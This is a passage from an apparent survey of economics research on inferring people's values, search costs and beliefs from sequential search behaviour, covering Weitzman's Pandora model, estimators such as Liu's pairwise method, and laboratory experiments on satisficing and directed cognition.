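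To see how a cost shifter helps, suppose that some people have to travel twice as far as others to every option, and that the search cost is proportional to distance. Among people who live nearby, 80% stop after the first option. This is compatible with a search cost of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 1, or a search cost of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. Among people who live twice as far away, 92% would stop after the first option under the first explanation and 95% under the second. The researcher can tell the two explanations apart, but will need a lot of data because the difference is so small.

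The method fails if the cost shifter also affects value. For example, distance to a dealership may affect how much a buyer values a car, since she may have to take it back there for repairs. A product's position on a web page is another possible cost shifter, but shoppers may take a high position as a sign of quality.

### Quality that the researcher can't measure

Even good search logs may omit some of what people see before they click. A hotel with attractive photographs can charge more and still get clicks. A researcher who has no measure of the photographs will underestimate how much people dislike high prices. If the site also puts attractive hotels near the top, the researcher will overestimate the effect of position.

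Liu (2021), in *Sequential Search Models*, avoids this by comparing different people's searches of the same two products. Suppose hotel 1 is better than hotel 2 in ways the researcher can't measure, but by the same amount for everyone. Take two people for whom the hotels are equally easy to examine. Hotel 1 is $30 cheaper for the first person and $10 cheaper for the second. The difference in quality is the same for both people, so if the first is more likely than the second to examine hotel 1 first, the reason must be the price.

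The *pairwise maximum rank* estimator makes this comparison for many pairs of people and finds the weights that most often correctly predict which of the two is more likely to open a given product first. It estimates the effect of search costs by comparing people who see the same attributes but face different costs. The researcher needs to know only which of two products a person opened first, or that she opened one and not the other. The researcher doesn't need to know the distribution of ε, but the method recovers only relative weights and assumes that everyone sees the same difference in quality.

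Liu tested the method on two sets of Expedia searches, one with hotels listed in random order and the other with the site's normal ranking. The estimated effect of position was between $0.11 and $0.36, and the two sets gave similar results. The standard method overestimated the effect by at least $1.17 when it ignored unmeasured quality, and by at least $2.99 when it assumed the wrong distribution for ε. The agreement between the two sets is good evidence that the method removes the bias from the site's ranking, though Liu marked the draft as preliminary and incomplete.

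### Making the models easier to estimate

The probability of a given search log is the probability that all its inequalities hold at once. There is no simple formula for this, so researchers usually draw random values for μ and ε and count how often the draws reproduce what a person did. When there are many options, almost no draws do, and researchers have to use very large numbers of draws or adjust the method in ways that can affect the estimates.

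Zhang (2025), in *Estimating Sequential Search Models Based on a Partial Ranking Representation*, replaces the stage-by-stage inequalities with a single ranking, like the chain for Maria's search. The key quantity is the smaller of the value of the option she took and the reservation value of the last option she examined. The values of the other options she examined and the reservation values of those she left unexamined must all be below it. Zhang's method is easier to program than earlier ones and slightly more accurate, and it can still be used when part of the log is missing.

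Wei and Jiang (2025), in *Pre-Training Estimators for Structural Models*, train a neural network on about a million simulated data sets with known preferences and search costs. The network learns to infer these from patterns such as how strongly price affects clicks. On 12 real data sets, it took a few seconds to produce estimates similar to those of the standard method, which was thousands of times slower. Wei and Jiang also set the standard deviations of μ and ε to 1, so their method doesn't solve the problem of measuring the benefit of search.

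### Inferring costs from when an agent stops

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in which the observer doesn't see what the agent learned before acting. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020) consider an agent who gathers evidence until she is ready to act. For example, a doctor orders tests until she decides to treat a patient or send him home. Each test and each wrong decision has a cost.

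The observer knows how common the illness is, which patients had it, and how often the doctor treated patients with and without it, but doesn't know the tests' results, accuracy, or costs. To make up for this, the observer watches the doctor in at least two environments. The tests and their costs are the same in each, but the consequences of her final decisions differ, perhaps because one clinic uses a treatment with worse side effects.

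The method looks for decision costs that satisfy two sets of inequalities. The first set requires that each final action is the best one, given what it reveals about the patient. Let s_m(x, a) be the cost of action a in environment m when the true state is x, and let p_m(x|a) be the probability of that state given that the doctor chose a. Then for every alternative action b,

Σₓ p_m(x|a) [s_m(x, a) − s_m(x, b)] ≤ 0.

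The second set compares the environments. Let L₁(2) be the lowest expected decision cost that someone in environment 1 could achieve by knowing only what the doctor decided in environment 2, and define the other combinations in the same way. With two environments, the condition is

L₁(1) + L₂(2) ≤ L₁(2) + L₂(1).

To see why, let K₁ and K₂ be the expected costs of the tests she orders in each environment. In environment 1, she could have followed her testing procedure from environment 2. Since she didn't, L₁(1) + K₁ can't be more than L₁(2) + K₂. Likewise, L₂(2) + K₂ can't be more than L₂(1) + K₁. When we add the two inequalities, the costs cancel, so the observer doesn't need to know them.

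The observer can't calculate how well the doctor would have done with a procedure she never used, because that depends on how accurate the tests are. The observer can only compare the procedure the doctor used in one environment with those she used in others, so the method needs more than one environment.

For the same reason, the test is weaker than a test of full optimality. A doctor who orders the same pointless medical test in every environment will pass, because none of her own procedures avoids it. The inequalities also hold if every decision carries the same loss whatever the patient's condition, which is much like interpreting Maria as wanting nothing. The observer has to rule this out by assumption, for example that correct decisions carry no loss and mistakes carry some.

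Even with unlimited data, the method gives a range of possible costs. In one simulation, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy made these assumptions, treated the cost of gathering evidence as known, and picked a single estimate from the range. With 100 environments, the estimate was within about 4% of the true costs, compared with about 24% for guessing the average cost every time. But this was the smallest error they found as they varied one of the method's settings, and an observer who didn't know the true costs couldn't choose the setting that way.

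### Looking for a hidden target

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also apply the method to *Bayesian search*, in which an agent looks for something hidden in one of several places. Searching place a costs l(a). If the target is there, she finds it with probability α(a), and if she doesn't find it she can search the same place again. After each failure she updates her beliefs, so that π(a) is the current probability that the target is in place a. The best policy is always to search the place with the highest value of

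π(a) α(a) / l(a).

The observer knows the agent's initial beliefs and how often, on average, she searches each place for each location of the target. The order of her searches isn't needed. Let N_m(a) be the average number of times she searches place a in environment m, weighted by her initial beliefs about where the target is. If her behaviour in environment m is at least as good there as her behaviour in environment n would be, then

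Σₐ l_m(a) [N_m(a) − N_n(a)] ≤ 0.

Suppose Maria has lost her keys. She thinks there is a 60% chance they are in the kitchen and a 40% chance they are in the garage, and she always finds them if she looks in the right place. When she is indoors, she starts with the kitchen, so she searches the kitchen every time and the garage 40% of the time. When she is outdoors, she starts with the garage, so she searches the garage every time and the kitchen 60% of the time.

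Let the cost of searching the kitchen be 1 in both cases, and let g be the cost of searching the garage. When she is indoors, her own policy costs 1 + 0.4g and the other policy would cost 0.6 + g. Since she prefers her own, g must be at least 2/3. When she is outdoors, the same comparison shows that g is at most 2/3. The observer learns a range for the relative cost in each environment, and observing her in more environments can narrow the ranges.

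This recovers how hard it is for Maria to search each place, but not how much she values anything. Her keys are worth the same to her wherever she finds them, and she stops searching once she finds them. When she looks for a job, the adverts describe different jobs, and she has to decide whether the best one so far is good enough. That decision makes her search informative about her values.

The two problems also differ in what Maria learns from each step. If the keys aren't in the kitchen, they are more likely to be in the garage, but in Weitzman's model she learns nothing about the other jobs from reading one advert. An observer who applied the method for hidden targets to her job search would attribute everything she did to costs and probabilities, and would miss that she stopped because she liked job B.

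## How values, costs and beliefs can be mistaken for one another

In Weitzman's model, Maria's expectations and the effort of reading adverts affect her search only through the reservation values. Different combinations of values, costs and beliefs can produce the same reservation values, so a record of everything she examined and chose may not be enough to determine what she values.

### Three prizes that lead to the same behaviour

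In the earlier three-box example, box C contains a prize of 20 with probability 0.1 and costs 1.5 to open, which gives it a reservation value of 5. Now let the prize be any amount V above 5, and let the cost of opening the box be 0.1(V − 5). The reservation value is then

z = V − 0.1(V − 5)/0.1 = 5,

whatever V is. Boxes A and B stay as they were.

| Prize in C | Cost of opening C | Reservation value of C | Pandora's expected net payoff | Her gain if someone told her for free what C contains |
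|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 5 | 6.45 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 5 | 6.45 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 5 | 6.45 | 9.31 |

In every row, Pandora opens C only if A and B are both empty, and takes the prize if she finds one. The observer can't tell whether C's prize is the least valuable of the three or worth ten times as much as A's. Choice process data don't help, because she never has to choose between C's prize and another.

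Changing the other boxes wouldn't distinguish these cases either. Pandora opens C only when she has nothing worth more than 5 and no other closed box has a reservation value above 5, so any prize above 5 ends her search. But the last column shows that the difference matters to anyone trying to help her. If the prize is 6, an assistant who checks C for her saves her almost nothing. If it is 100, checking C is the most useful thing the assistant could do.

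Information from outside the search record can separate the three cases:

- **A measured cost.** By varying Pandora's outside option, the observer can find that she stops opening C once she has something worth 5. Her success rate shows that the probability of a prize is 0.1. If the observer also knows that opening C costs 1.5, the prize must be 5 + 1.5/0.1 = 20.
- **A cost that varies in a known proportion.** If C alone becomes 10% cheaper to open, its reservation value rises to 5.1 if the prize is 6, to 6.5 if it is 20, and to 14.5 if it is 100. Since A has a reservation value of 8 and B one of 6, Pandora will open C last, second or first.
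- **A direct reading of the prize.** After she finds the prize in C, the observer can unexpectedly offer her other prizes in exchange. If she refuses one worth 10 but accepts one worth 50, C's prize is worth between 10 and 50 to her. The offer has to be a surprise, since expecting it could change how she searches.

Some changes in cost do not distinguish the three cases. For example, a fixed fee of 0.2 for opening C lowers its reservation value from 5 to 3 in all of them. A researcher who uses a cost shifter therefore needs to know how large the change is relative to the original cost.

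### When the observer doesn't know how much an inspection reveals

So far we have assumed that opening a box shows Pandora exactly what its prize is worth to her. But Maria may read an advert and still be unsure whether she would like the job. In *Feasible Search Behavior*, Sato and Shirakawa (2024) ask what an observer can infer without knowing how much each inspection reveals.

In the model, each box contains a prize worth either L or a higher value H. Pandora knows the probability λᵢ that box i contains the better prize, and so its average value μᵢ. When she opens the box, she pays cᵢ and sees a signal that may reveal the prize's value fully, partly or not at all, which she uses to revise her estimate. She has no outside option and can take only a box she has opened, so she always opens at least one.

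An *information structure* specifies how informative the signal from each box is. For a given information structure, Pandora's rule still applies, with her revised estimates in place of the actual prizes. The reservation value of box i ranges from μᵢ − cᵢ, if opening the box gives her no information about the prize, to H − cᵢ/λᵢ, if opening it reveals the prize completely.

The observer sees how often Pandora opens each box. Sato and Shirakawa call a list of these probabilities *feasible* if it is optimal under some information structure. Their main theorem shows that the feasible lists form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Let m be the highest value of μᵢ − cᵢ among all the boxes, and define

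pᵢ = 1 − cᵢ/(H − m) and qᵢ = 1 − (μᵢ − cᵢ − L)/(m − L).

Roughly, pᵢ is the highest probability that Pandora keeps searching after opening box i, and qᵢ is the lowest. We find a corner by choosing an order for the boxes and a cut-off point. Pandora opens the boxes up to the cut-off as often as the pᵢ allow, and the later boxes as rarely as the qᵢ allow.

More surprisingly, one information structure can produce every feasible search behaviour, depending on how Pandora breaks ties. Each signal moves her estimate to L, m or H, and every box has a reservation value of m. She is therefore happy to open the boxes in any order, and whenever her best estimate so far is m, she is equally happy to stop or continue.

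This structure also gives her an expected payoff of m, the lowest possible under any information structure. She would do equally well if the signals told her nothing and she took the box with the highest μᵢ − cᵢ. So even a long search is not evidence that someone benefits from searching. Sato and Shirakawa point out that a shopping site paid for each visit to a product page could use this structure to choose what the pages reveal.

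If the boxes are similar enough, small changes to the signals can bring Pandora's behaviour as close as we like to any corner, however she breaks the remaining ties, so the result doesn't depend on her tie-breaking.

### Two boxes and a limit on the search cost

Suppose there are two boxes, each equally likely to contain a prize worth 0 or 1. Each costs c to open. Pandora always opens the first box and opens the second 80% of the time.

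An observer who assumes that opening a box reveals its prize can't explain this. Under that assumption, Pandora would stop if the first prize were worth 1 and continue if it were worth 0, so she would open the second box 50% of the time. This is true for any cost c below 0.5, so no estimate of c can make the model fit.

If the observer allows for less informative signals, the highest probability of opening the second box is

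p = 1 − c/(1 − (0.5 − c)) = 0.5/(0.5 + c).

For p to be at least 0.8, c can't be more than 0.125. At exactly 0.125, opening a box could give Pandora good news 20% of the time, telling her that the prize is worth 1, and lower her estimate to 0.375 the rest of the time. Her estimates then average 0.5, as they must. The second box has a reservation value of 1 − 0.125/0.2 = 0.375, so she is just willing to open it after bad news from the first.

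The same signals also explain her behaviour at any lower search cost. If c is 0.01, the second box has a reservation value of 0.95, so she definitely opens it after bad news and still stops after good news. The data therefore put an upper limit on the search cost but don't rule out costs arbitrarily close to zero.

If the observer doesn't know the probability λ of a good prize either, the condition becomes

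c ≤ (1 − λ)/4.

Pandora's search limits which combinations of opening cost and typical box quality are possible. If 90% of the boxes contain the good prize, opening one can cost at most 0.025.

Sato and Shirakawa's Proposition 3 extends this result to any number of identical boxes. Number the boxes so that v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ vₙ, where vᵢ is the probability that Pandora opens box i. The parameters fit the data exactly when the probabilities add up to at least 1 and, for every k from 1 to n,

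v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ ≤ 1 + p + … + pᵏ⁻¹.

Since p falls as the cost rises, only the upper limit on the cost depends on the data. An observer who sees very little search may learn nothing about the cost. In the example with two boxes, if Pandora opens the second box no more than half the time, every cost the model allows fits her behaviour. She may leave it closed because boxes are hard to open or because she learns too little from opening them.

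### How general the result is

The main theorem assumes that the prizes have only two possible values, that opening one box gives no information about the others, and that the boxes don't differ too much. The last assumption means that, for any two boxes, the highest reservation value one could have must be at least as high as the lowest the other could have. Otherwise, some search orders could never be optimal. For example, the theorem doesn't apply if one job is so attractive that Maria will always read its advert first.

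Sato and Shirakawa also consider an observer who sees which box Pandora finally takes. If μᵢ − cᵢ is the same for every box, the feasible combinations of search and choice again form a polytope, and a single information structure with the lowest possible payoff can produce them all. This result holds even when prizes can take more than two values.

Choice data can tighten the upper limit on the cost c. In the two-box example, Pandora opens the second box only if it has a reasonable chance of being better than the first, so she must take it in at least c/(0.5 + c) of the searches in which she opens it. If she opens it 80% of the time but takes it in only 10% of those searches, c can't be more than about 0.056, less than half the earlier limit. But costs close to zero still fit, so the observer has no lower limit even with complete data on her openings and choices.

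The same mathematics applies if opening a box does reveal its prize but the observer knows only each box's average prize, not how much the prizes vary. The distribution of actual prizes then replaces the distribution of Pandora's estimates. Economists who estimate search costs usually assume that inspection fully reveals value, and many also fix the spread of the hidden part of value. If they drop either assumption, a precise estimate of the cost may become a wide range.

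### When the agent is wrong about her options

Pandora has had correct beliefs in all these examples. Ursu and colleagues explain that researchers usually assume this because they can't observe consumers' beliefs. If her beliefs may be wrong, they are another possible explanation for every box she leaves closed.

Here are three versions of Pandora, who differ only in how they see box C:

| | Prize in C | Probability she gives it | Cost of opening C | Reservation value |
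|---|---|---|---|---|
| She underrates C | 20 | 0.05 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| She likes the prize less | 10 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| She finds C harder to open | 20 | 0.1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The true probability is 0.1 in each case. With an outside option worth 0, none of the three ever opens C, so their search records are identical. An assistant should tell the first woman the true probability. C isn't worth opening for the second, while the third would benefit if the assistant opened it for her.

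An observer who infers values from how choices respond to changes would also conclude that the woman who underrates C doesn't care about its prize. If the prize rises from 20 to 25 and she knows this, the box's reservation value rises only to −0.25, so she still leaves it closed.

Someone who overrates an option is likely to examine it and be disappointed, which can correct her belief. If she underrates it, she may never examine it and so never discover her mistake. In that case, watching her for longer won't help the observer unless something else changes her beliefs or makes the option easier to examine.

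*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies a related model, in which people decide how much costly information to gather before they choose, and shows how much an observer can learn without knowing their beliefs. Two parts of utility and the cost of information each depend on their own observed variables. In the benchmark case without unobserved differences in taste, choices reveal the first part and the cost of information even if people have mistaken beliefs that the observer doesn't know. If the observer can recover all of the second part, choices also reveal the beliefs. Otherwise, the observer can recover only certain features of that part.

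### Comparing what people examine with what they choose

Search logs contain some evidence about beliefs. Suppose Maria tends to open adverts from large firms first, but after reading several adverts, she is no more likely to take a job at a large firm than a similar job at a small one. She probably doesn't care about size itself, but expects large firms to offer something she can't see in the search results, such as shorter hours. Once she has read the adverts, she knows the hours and doesn't need to guess them from the firm's size.

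*Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (2022) separates beliefs from preferences by comparing how an attribute affects which options people examine with how it affects which of those they choose. If the effect on what they examine is larger, the gap shows what they expected the attribute to tell them.

This comparison doesn't work for an attribute that may also affect the search cost, such as an advert's position on the page. Maria may open the top advert first because it is easier to reach or because she thinks the site puts the best jobs there. Either reason would affect which adverts she opens, but not how much she likes a job after reading about it.

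Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024) point out in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* that showing products in random order doesn't separate the effect of search costs from the effect of beliefs, because shoppers who don't know the order is random may still expect the best products to be at the top. In their experiment, they therefore told some participants that the order was random.

In the experiment, 961 participants each made ten choices from lists of ten products. Each product had a visible bonus and a hidden one, and participants paid one point to reveal a hidden bonus. They earned both bonuses of the product they chose, minus their search costs, so the researchers knew what every product was worth. One group knew the products were in random order. A second group also saw them in random order but wasn't told. A third group saw the highest hidden bonuses generally near the top of the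 list and wasn't told either.

All three groups were more likely to examine products near the top. In both groups with random lists, moving a product down one place reduced how often participants examined it by as much as taking about 0.3 points off its visible bonus. In the third group, the effect was equivalent to 0.55 points. Participants who knew the order was random had no reason to expect the top products to be better, so the researchers attribute their behaviour to search costs, which include differences in attention. Much of the larger effect in the third group came from beliefs participants formed during the experiment. On the first list, position had the same effect in all three groups.

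In a second study, the researchers switched the list from an informative order to a random one without telling participants, as a website might in an ordinary experiment. Participants kept favouring the top of the list for several rounds. A researcher who looked only at the random lists would have mistaken their leftover belief that the order was informative for search costs.

Mistaking beliefs for costs affects predictions about how people will fare. Suppose a shopping site starts putting the products that are worst for shoppers in the top two places. If shoppers look there first to save effort, they will keep doing so, but if they look there because they expect good products, they will learn to look elsewhere. A model that ignored beliefs predicted that shoppers would lose 3.3% of the benefit they get from shopping on the site, while a model that allowed for learning predicted a loss of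 0.84%.

### Asking people what they believe

Researchers can also measure beliefs directly. Jindal and Aribarg (2018), in *The Importance of Price Beliefs in Consumer Search*, asked 281 people to search for the best price on a kitchen mixer. Before the search and after each price they saw, participants estimated how many of 100 sellers charged less than each of four amounts. The researchers paid them more for accurate answers and used the answers to estimate each person's beliefs about the full distribution of prices.

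Before searching, participants on average thought the mixer was cheaper than it was, and most overestimated how much prices varied. Their beliefs also differed a lot from one person to another. As they searched, the average price they expected moved about halfway towards each new price they saw.

Assuming that shoppers have correct beliefs about prices can bias the estimated search cost in either direction. The true prices averaged $325, with a standard deviation of $37. Suppose a shopper has found a price of $320 but believes the average is $280, with the same standard deviation. She expects to save about $43 by checking another seller, so if she stops, checking must cost her at least that much. A researcher who assumes she knows the true distribution of prices will calculate an expected saving of only $12, and may conclude that her search cost is much lower than it is. If she thought prices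 were higher than they are, the researcher could overestimate her search cost.

Researchers may not need to measure every detail of people's beliefs. Jindal and Aribarg found that they had to know the average price each person expected, but assuming that everyone had correct beliefs about the spread of prices made little difference to the estimated distribution of search costs.

In *Search and Biased Beliefs in Education Markets*, Agte, Allende and colleagues (2024) surveyed parents in Chile who were choosing a school for their child. They combined the answers with records of which schools 3,111 of the parents looked up online and which they applied to. Parents underestimated the number of schools nearby. They also tended to overrate the school they ranked first, on average by about half a category on the official four-category quality scale.

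Both mistakes make further search seem less worthwhile. A researcher who assumes that parents know the facts will attribute their lack of search to a high search cost, and may also misjudge what they want. For example, a parent who chooses a low-quality school because she thinks it is good will seem not to care much about quality. Using the survey data, Agte and colleagues' model predicted that giving parents full information would lead them to choose better schools. If the researchers had wrongly assumed that parents' perceptions were accurate, the model would have predicted that parents would choose worse ones.

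The survey data also changed the researchers' conclusions about how to help parents. In their model, removing search costs without correcting parents' beliefs achieved only about a third of the possible welfare gain and led children to lower-quality schools than before. Correcting parents' beliefs about the schools they knew and about what else was available achieved about two thirds of the gain. These figures depend on the model's assumption that parents look only one step ahead when deciding whether to continue searching. The parents had also volunteered for the study. But the researchers' randomised experiments confirmed that information changed what parents believed and where they applied.

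Beliefs about the chance of admission also affect how much parents search. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues show in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that parents who are too optimistic about admission may search too little. A parent who feels certain that her child will get into the first school on her list has little reason to look for a second. An observer might think she finds searching difficult or doesn't care about the other schools.

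Correcting a pessimistic belief can reduce search. Suppose Maria has a job worth 6 and reading an advert costs her 1. She believes that the advertised job has a 30% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0, so she expects an improvement of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and reads the advert. In fact, the job is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7. Its average value is 5, not 3 as she thought, but the expected improvement is only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If someone tells her the truth, she will stop reading such adverts, even though she now believes the jobs are better on average. An observer who saw only the change in her behaviour could easily conclude that she now believes they are worse.

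## Whether people search as the models say

All these methods assume a rule for how people examine options, when they stop looking and which one they choose. If people follow a different rule, an observer can infer the wrong values even from excellent data. Researchers can check the rule in experiments where they already know what each option is worth to the person choosing, usually because the options are sums of money.

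### Sums of money that take effort to read

Caplin and colleagues needed options that are easy to rank but take effort to evaluate. They offered students amounts of money written as additions and subtractions, such as "four plus eight minus four". They spelled out the numbers because students made almost no mistakes with numerals. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option had either three or seven operations. The options were worth about $4 on average and at most $35, and students saw a graph of the distribution before they started.

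In the standard task, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the most they could have earned. The miss rate was 7% with ten simple options and 65% with 40 complex ones. An observer who assumed the students had examined everything and made no errors would conclude that they often preferred less money to more.

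In a second experiment, 76 students chose from the same amounts, but their pay depended on what they had selected at a random moment in the first two minutes. This gave them a reason to select a better option as soon as they found one, and let the researchers collect choice process data. If students examine options one at a time and understand each one, they should switch only to options worth more.

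Most of them did. Caplin and colleagues compared each student with 1,000 simulated students who switched at random, and 68 of the 76 were more consistent than at least 95% of their simulated counterparts. With a measure that also counts how much money each bad switch lost, the number falls to 62, because some of the mistakes were large. The results for the 68 students were:

| Options | Operations in each | Took the best option | Selections consistent with switching only to higher values |
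|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 3 | 77% | 94% |
| 40 | 3 | 67% | 95% |
| 10 | 7 | 54% | 84% |
| 20 | 7 | 49% | 82% |
| 40 | 7 | 23% | 86% |

Longer lists made students much less likely to find the best option, but hardly affected whether they switched from worse options to better ones. An observer who didn't know the options' values could therefore have learned a lot about them from the switches, even when the final choices were poor. This inference is less reliable for complex options, where about one selection in six doesn't fit this pattern.

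Students might also have chosen poorly because they examined every option but misread some of them. Caplin and colleagues tested this with a version of the logit model, in which people consider every option and see each value with a random error. To fit the choices from 40 complex options, the errors need a standard deviation of $7.25, although the average option is worth only about $4. Even with errors that large, the model predicts that students will miss the best option 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. It also predicts more switches to worse options than students made. The choices are therefore poorly explained by students considering every option with random error, at least when the errors have the form that the logit model assumes.

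### When the students stopped

To test for satisficing, Caplin and colleagues had to work out when students stopped searching. A student who later switched to another option had clearly kept searching. They counted a student as having stopped only if she submitted her choice while a better option remained on the list, because a student who already held the best option might have kept looking without finding anything to switch to.

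They estimated one aspiration level for each version of the task, assuming that all the students shared it and that it varied randomly from one decision to the next:

| Options | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

At every list length, the level is lower for complex options, as optimal search requires. The introduction to a draft of the paper states that levels rise with complexity, but the estimates in that draft fall. Healy's (2026) lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, give the same figures and describe them as falling.

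The estimated levels correctly describe between 78% and 90% of decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50% for guessing. Some students fitted the pattern poorly, but removing six whose decisions the levels described less accurately than guessing would barely changed the estimates. Students also didn't simply search for a fixed time, since those who found a valuable option first stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took much longer.

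### Why the level looks like a rule of thumb

The level also rises with the number of options, which optimal search doesn't require. We can see how much this matters by using the levels to calculate search costs. If a student's level z is optimal, the cost of examining an option is E[max(v − z, 0)]. Using the distribution of values in the experiment, and the levels that Caplin and colleagues estimated for the standard task, we get:

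| Options | Level, three operations | Implied cost | Level, seven operations | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.05 | 32 cents | $8.41 | 48 cents |
| 20 | $11.73 | 21 cents | $8.39 | 49 cents |
| 40 | $16.38 | 6 cents | $10.39 | 29 cents |

A simple sum takes as much effort to work out in a long list as in a short one. But an observer who assumed optimal stopping would conclude that each sum took about a fifth as much effort in a list of 40 as in a list of ten. The observer can use the level to judge roughly which options are good enough for a student in a given list, but not to infer a reliable search cost.

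A further test uses the payment scheme in the second experiment. As a round went on, it became more likely that the moment that determined the student's pay had already passed, so there was less to gain from finding something better. If J is the probability that this moment is still to come, the optimal level z satisfies

E[max(v − z, 0)] = c / J.

For example, if examining an option costs 32 cents, the level should start at about $10 and fall to about $7.30 once J has dropped to one half.

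Caplin and colleagues tested whether the level falls by comparing options students stopped at with options they passed over to keep searching. If the level is fixed, any option a student stops at must be worth more to her than any option she moves on from. If the level falls, this must still be true when she stopped at the first option earlier in its round than she moved on from the second in another round. Assuming a fixed level gave the wrong ranking in 24% of these comparisons, and assuming a falling level did so in 32%, so the students don't seem to have lowered their standards as the round went on.

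The students seem to have put less effort into searching when it was worth less, without recalculating the level from moment to moment. In four of the six versions of the task, the estimated level was lower under this payment scheme than in the standard task. The researchers also gave 29 students the standard task with a two-minute limit, and recorded 407 choices. Averaged over the six versions, students missed the best option 34% of the time with no limit, 40% with the limit, and 44% when their pay depended on a random moment. Such behavior fits Simon's account of a rough standard that works well enough in many situations.

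### Which option people examine first

Caplin and colleagues also studied the order of search. They gave 21 students lists of 20 sums, each with one to nine operations, and told them that neither complexity nor position on the screen was related to value. Pandora would start with the simplest sums, because they have the same distribution of values as the others and take less effort to work out. Eight students worked both from the top down and from simple to complex. Six worked only from the top down, three only from simple to complex, and three did neither.

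Starting at the top may save the effort of deciding where to look, but it affects what people choose. In the experiment with 76 students, about half searched from the top down, and they were less likely to find the best option when it was near the bottom. An observer who didn't know about this habit would overestimate how much people liked whatever was at the top.

A harder test of Pandora's rule needs options that differ in their prizes and probabilities. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, in *Costly Information Acquisition*, compared the rule with a simpler one that they call *directed cognition*. Someone who uses directed cognition chooses each step as if it were the last search she could make. If she already has a prize worth y, she investigates the project with the highest value of

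p(V − y) − c,

where V is the project's prize, p is the probability that it contains the prize, and c is the cost of finding out. She stops when no project has a positive value.

In one of their games, investigating a project costs $1, and students can take only a project that they know is a winner. One project is certain to pay $1, and the other two are risky:

| Project | Prize | Probability | Reservation value | Expected gain if this is the last search |
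|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $21 | 0.09 | $9.89 | $0.80 |
| Safer project | $10 | 0.76 | $8.68 | $5.84 |

Under Pandora's rule, students should investigate the long shot first, because they can still turn to the safer project if it fails, whereas under directed cognition they should start with the safer project.

The researchers had 129 students play ten games, including five where the two rules gave different first moves. In these five, 34% of first moves followed Pandora's rule and 63% followed directed cognition. Across the same five games, 47% of the students never followed Pandora's rule from start to finish, compared with 16% for directed cognition. In the other five games, both rules gave the same first move, and students made it 74% of the time.

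This is good evidence about how people plan, but starting with the wrong project costs very little. In the game above, the expected payoff is $7.11 if students start with the long shot and $7.03 if they start with the safer project. Students had little reason to work out the better order and little chance to learn it from their results. Gabaix and colleagues couldn't use the final outcomes to tell the two rules apart, partly because luck affected those outcomes so much.

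The difference matters more to an observer who uses the order of search to infer values. Suppose the observer knows everything about this game except how much the long shot's prize is worth to a student, and sees her investigate the safer project first. An observer who assumes she follows Pandora's rule would conclude that the long shot's reservation value is at most $8.68, so its prize is worth at most about $19.80 to her, when it is actually worth $21. An observer who assumes directed cognition would conclude only that the prize is worth less than $77, which is correct but much less informative.

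Gabaix and colleagues acknowledge that directed cognition may fail in other games. For example, if the long shot had a 10% chance of paying $70, students might investigate it first because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

### Searching among options with many attributes

Pandora's rule doesn't apply to many everyday choices, because people can examine an option a little at a time. In a second experiment by Gabaix and colleagues, 388 students chose among eight goods with ten attributes each. Every attribute was worth a positive or negative number of cents, and students earned the total for the good they chose. They could see the first attribute of each good but had to click to see any of the others, one at a time.

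Optimal search is too complicated to compute here, but directed cognition is still manageable. Let x be the difference between the expected value of a good and that of the best alternative, and let σ be the standard deviation of what some further clicks on the good will reveal. The expected gain from these clicks is

σφ(x/σ) − |x|Φ(−|x|/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. For example, if a good is 51 cents behind the best one and the next three clicks have a combined standard deviation of 63 cents, the expected gain is 7.5 cents. The model predicts that students will make the clicks with the highest expected gain for each click.

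When students had a fixed time for each choice, the directed cognition model predicted the good they took 54% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. But the students searched less selectively than the model predicts. Even for the goods that looked worst at the start, they clicked on at least two or three attributes on average, while the model predicts no more than one click.

In another version, students had 25 minutes and decided how long to spend on each choice. Gabaix and colleagues calculated from the students' expected earnings that the time for each click was worth about 0.49 cents. At this cost, the model predicts about 16 clicks per choice, but students made 26. The model matches that number only if a click costs 0.18 cents. If the 0.49-cent figure is right, an observer who used the model to infer the cost of a click from the number of clicks would underestimate it by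 more than half.

### When people can take an unopened box

In *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris had 60 people each play 100 rounds with two boxes. The risky box contained 100 coins with probability 0.25, and the safe box contained X coins with probability 0.5. X varied from 41 to 99, and people knew its value before each round. Opening a box cost 20 coins.

Half the participants searched under Weitzman's conditions, so they could take a box only after opening it. The reservation value is 100 − 20/0.25 = 20 for the risky box and X − 20/0.5 = X − 40 for the safe box. Participants should therefore open the risky box first if X is below 60 and the safe box first if X is above 60.

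The other half could open one box and then take the second without opening it. Their best policy is always to open the risky box first and, if it is empty, take the safe one unopened. They pay for one inspection whichever box they open, so the order matters only when both boxes contain a prize. They then get the prize in the box they opened, and the risky box has the larger prize.

People responded strongly to this difference. They opened the risky box first in 31% of rounds under Weitzman's conditions and in 76% when they could take an unopened box. But under Weitzman's conditions, they made every move correctly in only 58% of rounds. They opened the right box first 74% of the time, while always opening the safe box first would have been right about two thirds of the time. People under Weitzman's conditions also didn't improve in the second half of the experiment, while those who could take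 an unopened box did.

Lykopoulos and colleagues estimate that people under Weitzman's conditions switched from one box to the other when X was about 67, instead of 60. A slight taste for risk could explain this. As in the game with the long shot, mistakes about the order cost little. Starting with the wrong box lost people less than five coins on average, and 60 coins were worth one euro.

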